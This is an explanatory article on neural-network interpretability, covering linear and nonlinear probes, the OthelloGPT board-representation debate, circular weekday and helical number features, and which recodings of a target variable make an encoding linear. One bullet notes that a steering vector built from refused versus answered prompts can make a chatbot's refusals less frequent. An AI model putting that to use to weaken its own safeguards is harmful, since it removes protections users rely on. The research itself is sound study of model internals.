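# Nonlinear encodings in neural networks that no choice of target variable makes linear

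## Reading a variable from a network's hidden state

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a list of moves in a board game, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. These steps produce lists of numbers along the way, and interpretability researchers, who study the inside of such networks, try to find out which facts about the input those numbers encode. They can often recover a fact with a weighted sum, multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the results. Sometimes no weighted sum works, even though a more flexible method recovers the same fact almost without error. In that case, either the network encodes the fact in a nonlinear form, or the researchers have looked for a slightly different fact from the one it encodes.

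### Hidden states and target variables

A hidden state is the vector of activations at one place in a network. A recurrent network reads its input one token (a word, a piece of a word or a game move) at a time and updates a single hidden state at every token. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has a hidden state for each token after each layer. OthelloGPT, a small transformer, has 8 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers, so a sequence of 30 moves produces 240 hidden states. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

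The target variable is the quantity a researcher tries to read from the hidden state. It might be the token at position 3, the grammatical number of a subject, or the colour of the disc on one square of a board. The researcher chooses the variable and works out its true value for every input. It does not have to appear in the network's training data or objective.

### Linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed a simple way to read a variable from a hidden state. The method is to run the trained network on many inputs, record the hidden state *h* at one chosen place, and pair each recorded vector with the true value of the target. A small classifier is trained to predict the value from the vector, while the network is left unchanged. The classifier is then tested on inputs it has not seen. It computes softmax(*Wh*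 + *b*), where *W* has one row of weights for each possible value of the target, *b* adds a constant to each score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The prediction is the value with the highest score.

For a target with only two values, one row of weights is enough. After training, for example, a probe on a hidden state of two numbers might have the weights (2, −1) and the bias −0.5. For the hidden state (1.2, 0.4), the score is 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so the probe answers "yes" with a probability of about 82%. For (0.3, 0.9), the score is 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.8, so the answer is "no". The hidden states with a score of zero form a straight line that separates the "yes" answers from the "no" answers. Only the component of a movement along (2, −1), the direction perpendicular to this line, changes the score.

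Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers because the probes measure a network without disturbing it. They measure how well a weighted sum of the hidden state can predict a variable, rather than how much information the state holds about it. A later layer computes its hidden state from an earlier one, so it can't hold more information about the input. Yet when Alain and Bengio put probes into ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers. The pixels already contained the information about what the picture shows, and the layers rearranged it until a weighted sum could pick it out.

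### Nonlinear probes

For some simple arrangements of hidden states, no linear probe can classify every case correctly. Suppose the hidden state takes four values, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target is "yes" when the two numbers have the same sign. A linear probe with weights *u* and *v* and bias *b* would need positive scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Those scores are *u* + *v* + *b* and −*u* − *v* + *b*, which add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. The probe would also need negative scores at the other two points, which again add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be negative. Since *b* can't be both, the best linear probe gets only three of the four cases right. This target is the negation of exclusive or (XOR), which is just as hard for a linear probe.

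A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe classifies all four points correctly. It takes several weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each, and then takes weighted sums of the results. The nonlinear function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The score ReLU(*x* + *y*) + ReLU(−*x* − *y*) − 1, for example, is 1 at the two "yes" points and −1 at the two "no" points.

This flexibility makes it hard to tell whether the hidden state held the target or the probe computed it from simpler variables. In the example, each of the two numbers can be read by itself, and the probe combined them. A large enough probe could do much more. As Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a second powerful network used as a probe could extract the original input and work out the answer from scratch. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*,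 a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore advise researchers to run the same probe on a network with random weights as a baseline, and to be cautious when a linear probe fails but an MLP probe succeeds.

No probe, linear or otherwise, can show that the network uses the variable the probe reads, because a hidden state may contain information that no later step uses. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes as the reading predicts.

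### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual short statement of the linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, the space of all possible hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of this wording to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether the hypothesis is meant to cover all features or only some.

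Written out, the idea is that a hidden state is roughly a sum, *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, in which each φ is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature and each α gives the strength of that feature for the present input. Three widely used tools depend on this picture:

- A linear probe looks for a direction along which the hidden state varies with the target.
- A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the hidden state while the network runs, in order to change its behaviour. One recipe takes the average hidden state on prompts that a chatbot refuses and subtracts the average on prompts that it answers. Adding or removing the resulting vector makes refusals more or less frequent.
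- A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns without labels to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet by this method. When they strengthened it, the model's text turned to the bridge.

If a network stores a feature in another way, these tools may miss it or change it incorrectly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies this point to steering, whose reliability depends on where the hypothesis holds.

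Linearity also helps researchers trace where a feature comes from. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all earlier parts of the network, so a linear probe's score splits into one contribution from each part, and researchers can see which parts supplied the answer. A nonlinear readout can't be divided this cleanly. These advantages help explain why the hypothesis has become a common starting assumption. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They object that many authors invoke the hypothesis to justify their linear tools without testing it for the feature and layer they are studying.

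### The Othello case

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a straight line, so one move can change the colour of discs far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games made of random legal moves. The network received only the list of moves, with no information about the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases.

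Li and colleagues tested whether the hidden states encoded the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not far below the error of about 27% for a network with random weights. An MLP probe was wrong on only 1.7%. On the random network, the MLP did almost no better than the linear probe, so its accuracy on the trained network was unlikely to come from the probe alone. They then altered hidden states step by step until the MLP probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. They concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board and used it.

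The evidence was good enough that experts disagreed about whether the encoding was truly nonlinear. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, predicted that the MLP probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, expected the encoding to be nonlinear.

Nanda found the solution by looking at single neurons. Some were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same pair with the colours exchanged on even-numbered moves. This makes sense if the network encodes which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both sides in turn, and the rules are the same for both, so the legal moves depend only on whose discs are where.

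Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore changed the target to "mine", "yours" or "empty" without changing the network. Their accuracies at four depths, in percent, were as follows:

| Probe and target | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
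| MLP: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

A linear probe did better with the new target than the MLP had done with the old one. Linear probes had failed on the old target because of the sign puzzle described above. Let one number be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let another be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when the two numbers have the same sign. A black disc that stays in place alternates between mine and yours with every move, so the direction that represents "black" on one move represents "white" on the next, and no stable direction exists for a probe used on all moves. A linear probe that Nanda trained on only the odd or only the even moves was almost perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other half once he reversed its answers. He suspects that the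 MLP probe had learned to combine the two signs.

According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), in the three quarters of cases that the linear probe for black and white got right, it was mostly reading the placement of discs. When a probe already has the list of which discs the players put where, without the flips, access to the hidden state doesn't improve its accuracy on black and white (a change of −0.001), but improves its accuracy on mine and yours by 0.180.

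The new directions also worked in interventions. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states to flip a disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. They counted an average of 0.10 errors per case, against 0.12 for the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues and 2.72 with no intervention. A later test makes it unlikely that the network holds a second copy of the board, at least in linear form. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear probe reached 99.4% accuracy. Once the directions it used were removed, a newly trained probe reached only 33%, the level of random guessing among three answers.

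### What a failed probe leaves open

The conclusion that OthelloGPT encodes the board nonlinearly did not hold up, although nobody retracted the original paper. Nanda and colleagues, now including Wattenberg, wrote that their results did not contradict that paper. This is right in a narrow sense, because a linear probe cannot read black and white from this network. But a linear probe can read "mine" and "yours", and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate those labels back into black and white, so the two targets describe the same board.

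Their paper also generalizes the difficulty with a thought experiment, contributed by Wattenberg, about a network that computes the gravitational force between two bodies. One of its neurons has an activation equal to the square of the distance between the bodies. This neuron can be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or, equally, as a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be more natural, because Newton's law uses squared distance. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

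Restating the target variable can show that a seemingly nonlinear encoding is linear, as it did for Othello. Failing to find such a restatement is much weaker evidence that the encoding is nonlinear, because nobody may have tried the right one yet. In Othello, "mine" and "yours" looked obvious only afterwards. Some restatements also have to be excluded, because a researcher could choose the hidden state's own numbers as the target, and a linear probe would read them perfectly by copying them.

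The "onion" code found in some small recurrent networks is the leading candidate for a code that cannot be made linear by the Othello remedy of choosing a different target variable. These networks mark a token's place in a sequence by the length of a vector. When a linear probe fails on this or any other code, the researcher has to decide whether the encoding is nonlinear or the target was wrong. It is not obvious that any evidence could establish that the encoding is nonlinear.

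## What it means for an encoding to be linear

The board in OthelloGPT counts as linearly encoded because a linear probe could read it and adding a vector could change it. A hidden state can pass one of these tests and fail the other, but the literature often treats them as one. Barez and colleagues, for example, cite the success of linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders together as support for the weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that the hypothesis is a family of claims that identify a feature with different kinds of mathematical object.

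### Five properties

"Linear" can refer to at least five properties of an encoding. In the definitions below, *h* is the hidden state and *z* is the value of one variable or feature.

- A variable is readable if a linear probe recovers it on every input: the score *w*·*h* + *b* is close to *z* or, for a variable with several classes, the correct class scores highest.
- A set of features is additive if the hidden state is a sum with one contribution from each feature, *h* ≈ *v*₁ + *v*₂ + …, where each vector *v* depends on its own feature alone.
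- A feature scales if multiplying its contribution by a positive number changes its intensity and leaves its meaning alone. Twice the vector for "French" should mean "more strongly French", and never "Spanish".
- A variable is swappable if it has a subspace of its own. When a researcher replaces the part of *h* in that subspace with its value from another input, the output must change as if only that variable had changed.
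- A feature is one-dimensional if its contribution always lies along a single line, so that *v* = *z*φ for one fixed direction φ.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applies the swap to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Let *h*ₒ be the hidden state for one question and *h*_c the hidden state for another, and let *R* be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The swap replaces *h*ₒ with *h*ₒ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*_c − *R*ᵀ*h*ₒ). The term in brackets is the difference between the two states inside the subspace. Multiplying by *R* turns that difference back into a full vector, and the part of *h*ₒ outside the subspace doesn't change. If the subspace holds the starting month, a swap from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

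Swapping a variable's value can work even when no linear probe can read the variable. In the four-point example from the previous section, no linear probe can tell whether the two numbers have the same sign. But replacing both numbers at once reliably changes the answer, because the swap copies both numbers however the points are arranged in the plane.

### Writing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two of these properties. In their terms, features have a linear representation if the network writes them into the hidden state as a weighted sum of fixed directions, with one "representation vector" for each feature. The features are linearly accessible if a later step can read each one with a probe vector *b* such that *b*·*h* differs from *z* by less than a small error ε on every input in a given set.

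A feature's representation vector and probe vector can point in different directions. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 has the hidden state 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). The probe vector for cat, (1, −1), is perpendicular to happy's representation vector, and it returns 5 − 3 = 2, the correct strength of cat. The probe vector for happy, (0, 1), returns 3. Using cat's representation vector as its probe would return 5 instead of 2, because happy would add 3 to the result.

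Yao and colleagues reach the same distinction by changing the units. If every value of the hidden state's first coordinate doubles, a steering vector, which is added to the hidden state, must also double in that coordinate, while a probe's weight on it must halve. The two are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are lists of the same length, and success with one is only indirect evidence about the other.

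A network can also write features additively in a form that no linear map reads. Let it store two features in a single number, *h* = *z*₁ − *z*₂, where neither strength is ever negative and the two are never active together. ReLU(*h*) returns *z*₁ exactly, and ReLU(−*h*) returns *z*₂. A linear readout of *z*₁ would have to give 0 at *h* = −1, 0 at *h* = 0 and 1 at *h* = 1, and no straight line does that. (A linear classifier can still tell whether the first feature is fully on, with a threshold at 0.5.)

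*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports such opposite pairs in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. When autoencoders with a ReLU had to fit 12 features into 6 to 10 hidden numbers, they arranged the features in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative readings.

Garg and colleagues calculate how many more neurons a layer needs when its features must be read linearly. Suppose the layer stores *m* features, of which at most *k* are active on any input. If the decoder may be nonlinear, a number of neurons proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough, by a classical result from signal processing. If the decoder must be linear, about *k*² log *m* neurons are enough, and at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. Ignoring logarithms, doubling *k* roughly doubles the number of neurons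 required with a nonlinear decoder and quadruples it with a linear one.

The square comes from interference between features. When *k* features are active, each can add error to the reading of another, and these errors may all have the same sign. To keep their total below ε, each must stay below about ε/*k*. Random directions in a space of *d* dimensions are that close to perpendicular only if *d* grows with (*k*/ε)². The number of linearly accessible features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The lower bound also applies to probes that only classify features as present or absent, so adding a bias and an activation function would not help much.

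### Readable features that do not add up

Linear decodability does not imply additivity either. If the hidden state is (*x*, *y*, *xy*), a linear probe can recover *x* and *y* perfectly, but the third number is not a sum of one contribution from *x* and one from *y*. *Beyond Decodability* reports that vision models trained from scratch often had features that were linearly decodable but not additive, and that these models failed to generalize to new combinations of familiar concepts. The features became additive only with highly diverse training data.

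Additivity can also fail when every feature is readable and one-dimensional, because there are too many features. For example, a language model might have 1,000 features for animals and 50 for attributes such as size, furriness and length of tail. Both sets lie in the same 50-dimensional subspace, and each animal's direction is a mixture of the attribute directions. Some circuits, the parts of the network that each carry out one small computation, read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the furriness direction to link furry animals to allergies. Since all these circuits work, both sets count as features that the model uses.

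When the model processes a text about an elephant, the elephant feature is 1 and the other animal features are 0, so the animal contributions add up to the elephant vector. The 50 attribute features each have a magnitude of about 1/√50, or 0.14, and their contributions add up to the same vector. The sum over all 1,050 features is therefore twice the hidden state. Halving every value corrects the sum, but it sets the elephant feature to 0.5 when the elephant circuit reads 1. A diagram of that circuit would wrongly show half of its input arriving through the 50 attributes.

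One could count only the attributes as features, since the model can't represent an elephant apart from the attributes of elephants. The hidden state is then a sum of its features again, but the elephant circuit, which reads a single direction, has to be described as 50 connections. Counting only the animals is worse for the circuits that read size, because each would need 1,000 connections. The example is constructed, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is in trained networks. It does show that additivity is a property of a whole list of features, while readability is a property of each variable separately, so even a thousand successful probes would not show that a hidden state is the sum of the variables they read.

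A variable that a linear probe predicts successfully may not be a feature of the encoding. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, describes a code whose features are pairs of a colour and a shape. A linear probe can predict "red" by adding up the red pairs, although, according to the essay, the code has no feature for red.

### Olah's definition

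In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah proposed defining linear encodings by additivity and scaling. He conceded that the popular 2022 definition, which he had helped write, confused the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept the second claim and stated it as two requirements. "Composition as addition" means that the network represents several features together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that making a vector longer or shorter changes only how strongly it represents a feature.

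He drops one-dimensionality for a practical reason. Most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if some features need two or three dimensions, but if features don't add and scale, researchers would be "back to the drawing board" on questions as basic as how to understand a network's weights. He therefore wants "linear" to refer to whether features add and scale, which is the more serious question.

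*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) presents a formula from Modell and colleagues that expresses the same idea. In this formula, the hidden state is a sum of terms ρ*w*, one for each active feature. Here ρ is the feature's nonnegative intensity, and *w* is a unit vector that represents its current value and can point anywhere within the feature's own subspace. In the one-dimensional picture, *w* is fixed and only ρ can vary.

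The definition allows curved features. Each point on the curve lies on a ray from the origin (or from a fixed offset), and all points on that ray must mean the same thing at different intensities, so a change of meaning requires a change of angle. The onion code may be a real exception because it appears to use length to mark position. Olah also considers a third requirement, that a linear function can roughly recover a feature's intensity, but he is unsure how to state it or whether it belongs in the definition. Anthropic published the note as an informal update, and Olah expected the definition to change.

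### Seven days on a circle

Days of the week are the best-known test case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange the days in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day α sits at the angle 2πα/7, with coordinates cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7). The last column below gives the closest linear estimate of the day's number from those two coordinates, which is 3 − cosine − 2.08 × sine.

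| Day | Number | Cosine | Sine | Best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 4.00 |

The estimate puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. No other weights would fix this, because any linear function of the two coordinates rises and falls in one smooth wave around the circle, while the day's number climbs in six equal steps and then drops back to the start in one step. The angle is the day's number in other units, so no linear function can recover it either.

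A linear probe can read the cosine and the sine, since they are the coordinates themselves. It can also name the day by scoring each day with the dot product of the hidden state and that day's own point. The correct day then scores 1, and its neighbours score 0.62. A researcher who treats the target as seven classes will therefore find a linear encoding, while one who treats it as a number from 0 to 6 will not. Restating the target as coordinates or as classes changes nothing in the network, and whether either restatement is fair is a separate question.

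One-dimensionality is the property that fails. Engels and colleagues wanted to exclude two-dimensional features that are only two simpler features side by side. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. On the weekday circle, a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, so the two coordinates are not independent, and rotating the axes does not make them independent. No direction is inactive for most of the days either, because a straight line passes through at most two corners of a heptagon. Real hidden states never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how irreducible each feature is.

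To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the hidden state at the word "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if scaling represents intensity. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday, and Olah had suggested that such continuity would favour treating the days as one feature.

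The cosine and the sine could be counted as two one-dimensional features, but they would not scale as linear features should. Halving Tuesday's cosine alone changes the point's direction by about a third of the way towards Wednesday, while halving both leaves it pointing at Tuesday. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that encode a presence from features that encode a value, and a cosine on its own is the second kind.

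### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related curve for the numbers 0 to 99 in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They model the hidden state for a number *a* as a fixed matrix times a list of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, so they call this curve, which has four circles, a generalized helix.

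The numbers 37 and 47 are 10 apart on the line and at the same places on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, since they share a last digit. On the circle of period 100 they are 36 degrees apart. This time a linear probe can read the number itself, because the line encodes it. It can also read parity, because the cosine for period 2 is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. As with the weekday, a linear probe on the circle of period 10 can classify the last digit but can't output it as a quantity.

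To test how much of GPT-J's computation the formula captures, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model one addition problem, replaced the hidden state of its first number with the helix point for another number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The helix point raised the score by 7.21, while the other number's real hidden state raised it by 8.34. A fit using the nine directions along which the hidden states vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula probably doesn't succeed only because it is flexible.

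The helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so GPT-J may encode something about numbers that the helix's formula leaves out.

### Whether the models compute on the circle

A network can have a circle without using it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. The circle may come from the training text alone. Prieto and colleagues recorded which common words occur together in passages from Wikipedia and found that the twelve month names form a circle in these data, without any network involved. December often appears with January and Christmas, and July with summer.

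Feucht and colleagues tested how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August, and found that it uses ordinary addition in base 10. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does not move six steps around the circle of months from August, as one might guess.

They used subspace swaps to find where the model combined the starting month with the number of months to add, and located this step in the second half of layer 18. Just before it, swaps of either input worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swaps of the starting month worked far less often, while swaps of the answer worked almost every time. However, the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the five directions of greatest variation, so they could have missed a faint circle.

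Their other evidence does not depend on that search. When they swapped the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Swapping the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. These swaps into addition problems gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never produced the name of a month. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and they use periods such as 2, 5 and 10, never 7 or 12.

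This corrects the idea that the model rotates the weekday circle, but it is consistent with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state at the word "Monday", where the circle is present, and the answer changed to match. That shows that the model gets the day from the circle's plane, but not that the later arithmetic needs the days to lie in a ring. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition questions in one model, so other models may still rotate the circle.

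The circle and the helix are nonlinear only in that no single direction holds the whole feature, whatever computation follows. Their coordinates can be read, their contributions can be part of a sum, and researchers can replace them within a fixed subspace. The weekday circle also did well on the scaling test. Engels and colleagues agree with this reading, and say that "non-linear" in their argument refers to the number of dimensions. Lee and colleagues list circles and spirals, along with the onion code, as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which is correct if the hypothesis requires one direction per feature. Under Olah's definition, however, a circle of weekdays is a two-dimensional linear feature.

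## Which restatements of the target are allowed

A linear probe can't read the weekday as a number from 0 to 6, but it can read it as a pair of coordinates or as one of seven classes. If researchers may restate the target however they like, they can always find a version that a linear probe can read, whatever the network does. A claim that an encoding is or is not linear therefore needs a rule for which restatements are allowed.

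### Four kinds of recoding

Let *y* be the target's value on some input. A recoding replaces *y* with *z* = *r*(*y*), where the function *r* never maps two different values of *y* to the same *z*, so a function *g* recovers *y* from *z*, with *y* = *g*(*z*). Both *y* and *z* may be lists of several variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call such a one-to-one map a "translation" and use it to ask when a brain or a neural network carries out a given computation.

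Recodings come in four kinds:

- Relabelling exchanges the names of one variable's values, for example by calling black discs "1" and white discs "0" instead of the reverse.
- Coordinates replace one value with several numbers, such as the cosine and sine of a weekday's angle. In a one-hot code, a variable with *K* values becomes a list of *K* numbers, with a 1 in the place of the current value and 0 everywhere else.
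- A joint recoding computes new variables from several old ones. In Othello, "mine" combines a disc's colour with whose turn it is.
- A real-valued summary packs one or more variables into a single number.

Merging "black" and "white" into "occupied" is not a recoding, because nobody could recover the colour afterwards.

Restating the target as a real-valued summary can let a linear probe succeed where it failed on the original variables. Suppose the target is three bits, and the summary *s* = 4*b*₁ + 2*b*₂ + *b*₃ gives each of the eight combinations its own number from 0 to 7. If the hidden state is *s*, a linear probe can read the summary perfectly. It can also read *b*₁, with a threshold between 3 and 4. But it can't read *b*₃, because *b*₃ alternates between 0 and 1 as *s* rises and no single threshold separates its two values. If the network had stored the three bits as three separate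 numbers, a linear probe could have read both the bits and the summary.

For numbers in text, a researcher has the same choice and can use either the digits or the value as the target. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) used the value. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units had no clear advantage over a linear probe, so the models studied encoded the value linearly or nearly so.

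### What relabelling cannot do

When the target is a set of classes, relabelling them can't make a failed probe succeed. The proof uses only elementary algebra and is given here without a source.

A two-valued target has only two codings, the original and its reverse. If a linear probe with weights *w* and bias *b* gives a positive score exactly when the answer is "yes", negating both *w* and *b* makes the score positive exactly when the answer is "no". A linear probe therefore succeeds on both codings or on neither. Writing the two values as other numbers, such as 3 and 10, only rescales and shifts the output.

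When a researcher renames the classes, each class's row of weights and its bias can move to the new name. The scores stay the same, so the probe gets the same cases right. There are 5,040 ways to rearrange the names of the seven weekdays, and none of them changes the accuracy of the best linear classifier.

How the researcher numbers a variable's values matters when there are three or more of them and the probe has to output a single number. Suppose the hidden state is 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for blue. A linear probe can output those three numbers. If the researcher instead numbers red 0, green 2 and blue 1, a linear probe can't output them, because a line that gives 0 for red and 2 for green gives 4 for blue.

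The physics paper *Efficient Representation of multicategorical local Hilbert spaces* (2026) addresses the same problem in the inputs of networks that model quantum systems. If one number with *d* possible values encodes the class, a function of that number may need a polynomial of degree *d* − 1. With a one-hot code, a weighted sum is always enough, because any function of the class is the sum of its values, each multiplied by the matching 0 or 1. So if a linear probe can output the one-hot code exactly, another linear probe can output any numbering of the classes. This makes the one-hot code the hardest numerical target for a linear map. No linear map can output it in the colour example, because green's number would have to go from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

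### Two bits and their exclusive or

When a linear probe fails on a two-valued target, the only recoding that can help while keeping the target two-valued is a joint one. The smallest example has two bits, *a* and *b*, and their exclusive or, *c*, which is 1 when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1.

| *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the hidden state consists of two bits, *a* and *b*, and a researcher wants to recover *a* and *c*, where *c* is 1 exactly when *a* and *b* differ. A linear probe can recover *a* but not *c*, for the same reason that it can't tell whether two numbers have the same sign. Swapping the 0s and 1s in *c* doesn't help. But *b* is also 1 exactly when *a* and *c* differ, so the researcher can replace the pair (*a*, *c*) with (*a*, *b*) without losing information, and a linear probe can recover both. This is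 the Othello remedy, where *a* is the player to move, *b* is whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", and *c* is the disc's colour.

Joint recodings can also make a linearly readable target unreadable to a linear probe. Two bits can be restated as two other bits in 24 ways, one for each ordering of the four combinations. If the hidden state is (*a*, *b*), a linear probe can read both new bits in 8 of these restatements. In the other 16, one of the new bits is *c* or its reverse, which a linear probe cannot read.

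The table is symmetric, since each column is the exclusive or of the other two, so logic alone doesn't make *a* and *b* basic and *c* derived. If a network stored only *a* and *c*, a linear probe couldn't read *b*. A network could also store all three. The four combinations then form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a linear probe can read off the answer to any yes-or-no question about the two bits.

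Some language models seem to store the exclusive or of unrelated facts in a form that a linear probe can read. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong discussion, describes linear probes that read the exclusive or of apparently unrelated facts from LLaMA-2-13B. One pair was whether a statement began with the name Alice and whether it contained the word "not". A participant who tried a similar test on another model got above 90% accuracy on the separate facts but at most 75% on their exclusive or. That result is no evidence that the model stores the exclusive or, because a linear probe can get three of the four combinations right even if it doesn't.

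Another participant suggested that an exclusive or may count as a basic feature if it is very useful for the model to compute. "Mine" in Othello fits, since the legal moves depend on it.

### Why unrestricted recoding proves nothing

If every recoding is allowed, almost any encoding can be made linear, for example by using the hidden state itself as the target, which a linear probe can copy. If every input has its own hidden state, the state determines the input and so counts as a recoding of it. The target can also be a single number. When weekdays are encoded on a circle, a researcher could pick a direction along which the seven days have different positions and use each position as that day's number.

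The other trick is to give every state its own label. Let *c* now stand for the centroid of a label, the average of its hidden states. A nearest-centroid classifier chooses the label whose centroid is closest to the hidden state *h*. The squared distance is

|*h* − *c*|² = |*h*|² − 2*c*·*h* + |*c*|².

The term |*h*|² is the same for every label, so the label with the nearest centroid is the one with the largest value of 2*c*·*h* − |*c*|². This is the score that a linear probe gives a label when its weights are 2*c* and its bias is −|*c*|². In a network without noise, each state coincides with its own centroid and differs from all the others, so the probe always gives the correct label. Every noise-free, one-to-one encoding of a finite set of states is therefore linear in this sense.

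In the colour example, the centroids 0, 1 and 2 give the scores 0, 2*h* − 1 and 4*h* − 4. At *h* = 1 these are 0, 1 and 0, so the probe correctly outputs "green". Yet no linear probe could detect the yes-or-no target "is it green?", because green lies between the other two colours. The three-way probe would succeed for any three distinct points.

The seven-class probe for weekdays is weak evidence for the same reason. If the hidden state encoded only the day, the probe would succeed on any seven distinct points, whether they formed a ring or were scattered at random. In a real language model, the state also varies with the rest of the sentence, so a successful probe shows that flat boundaries separate the states for different days despite this variation.

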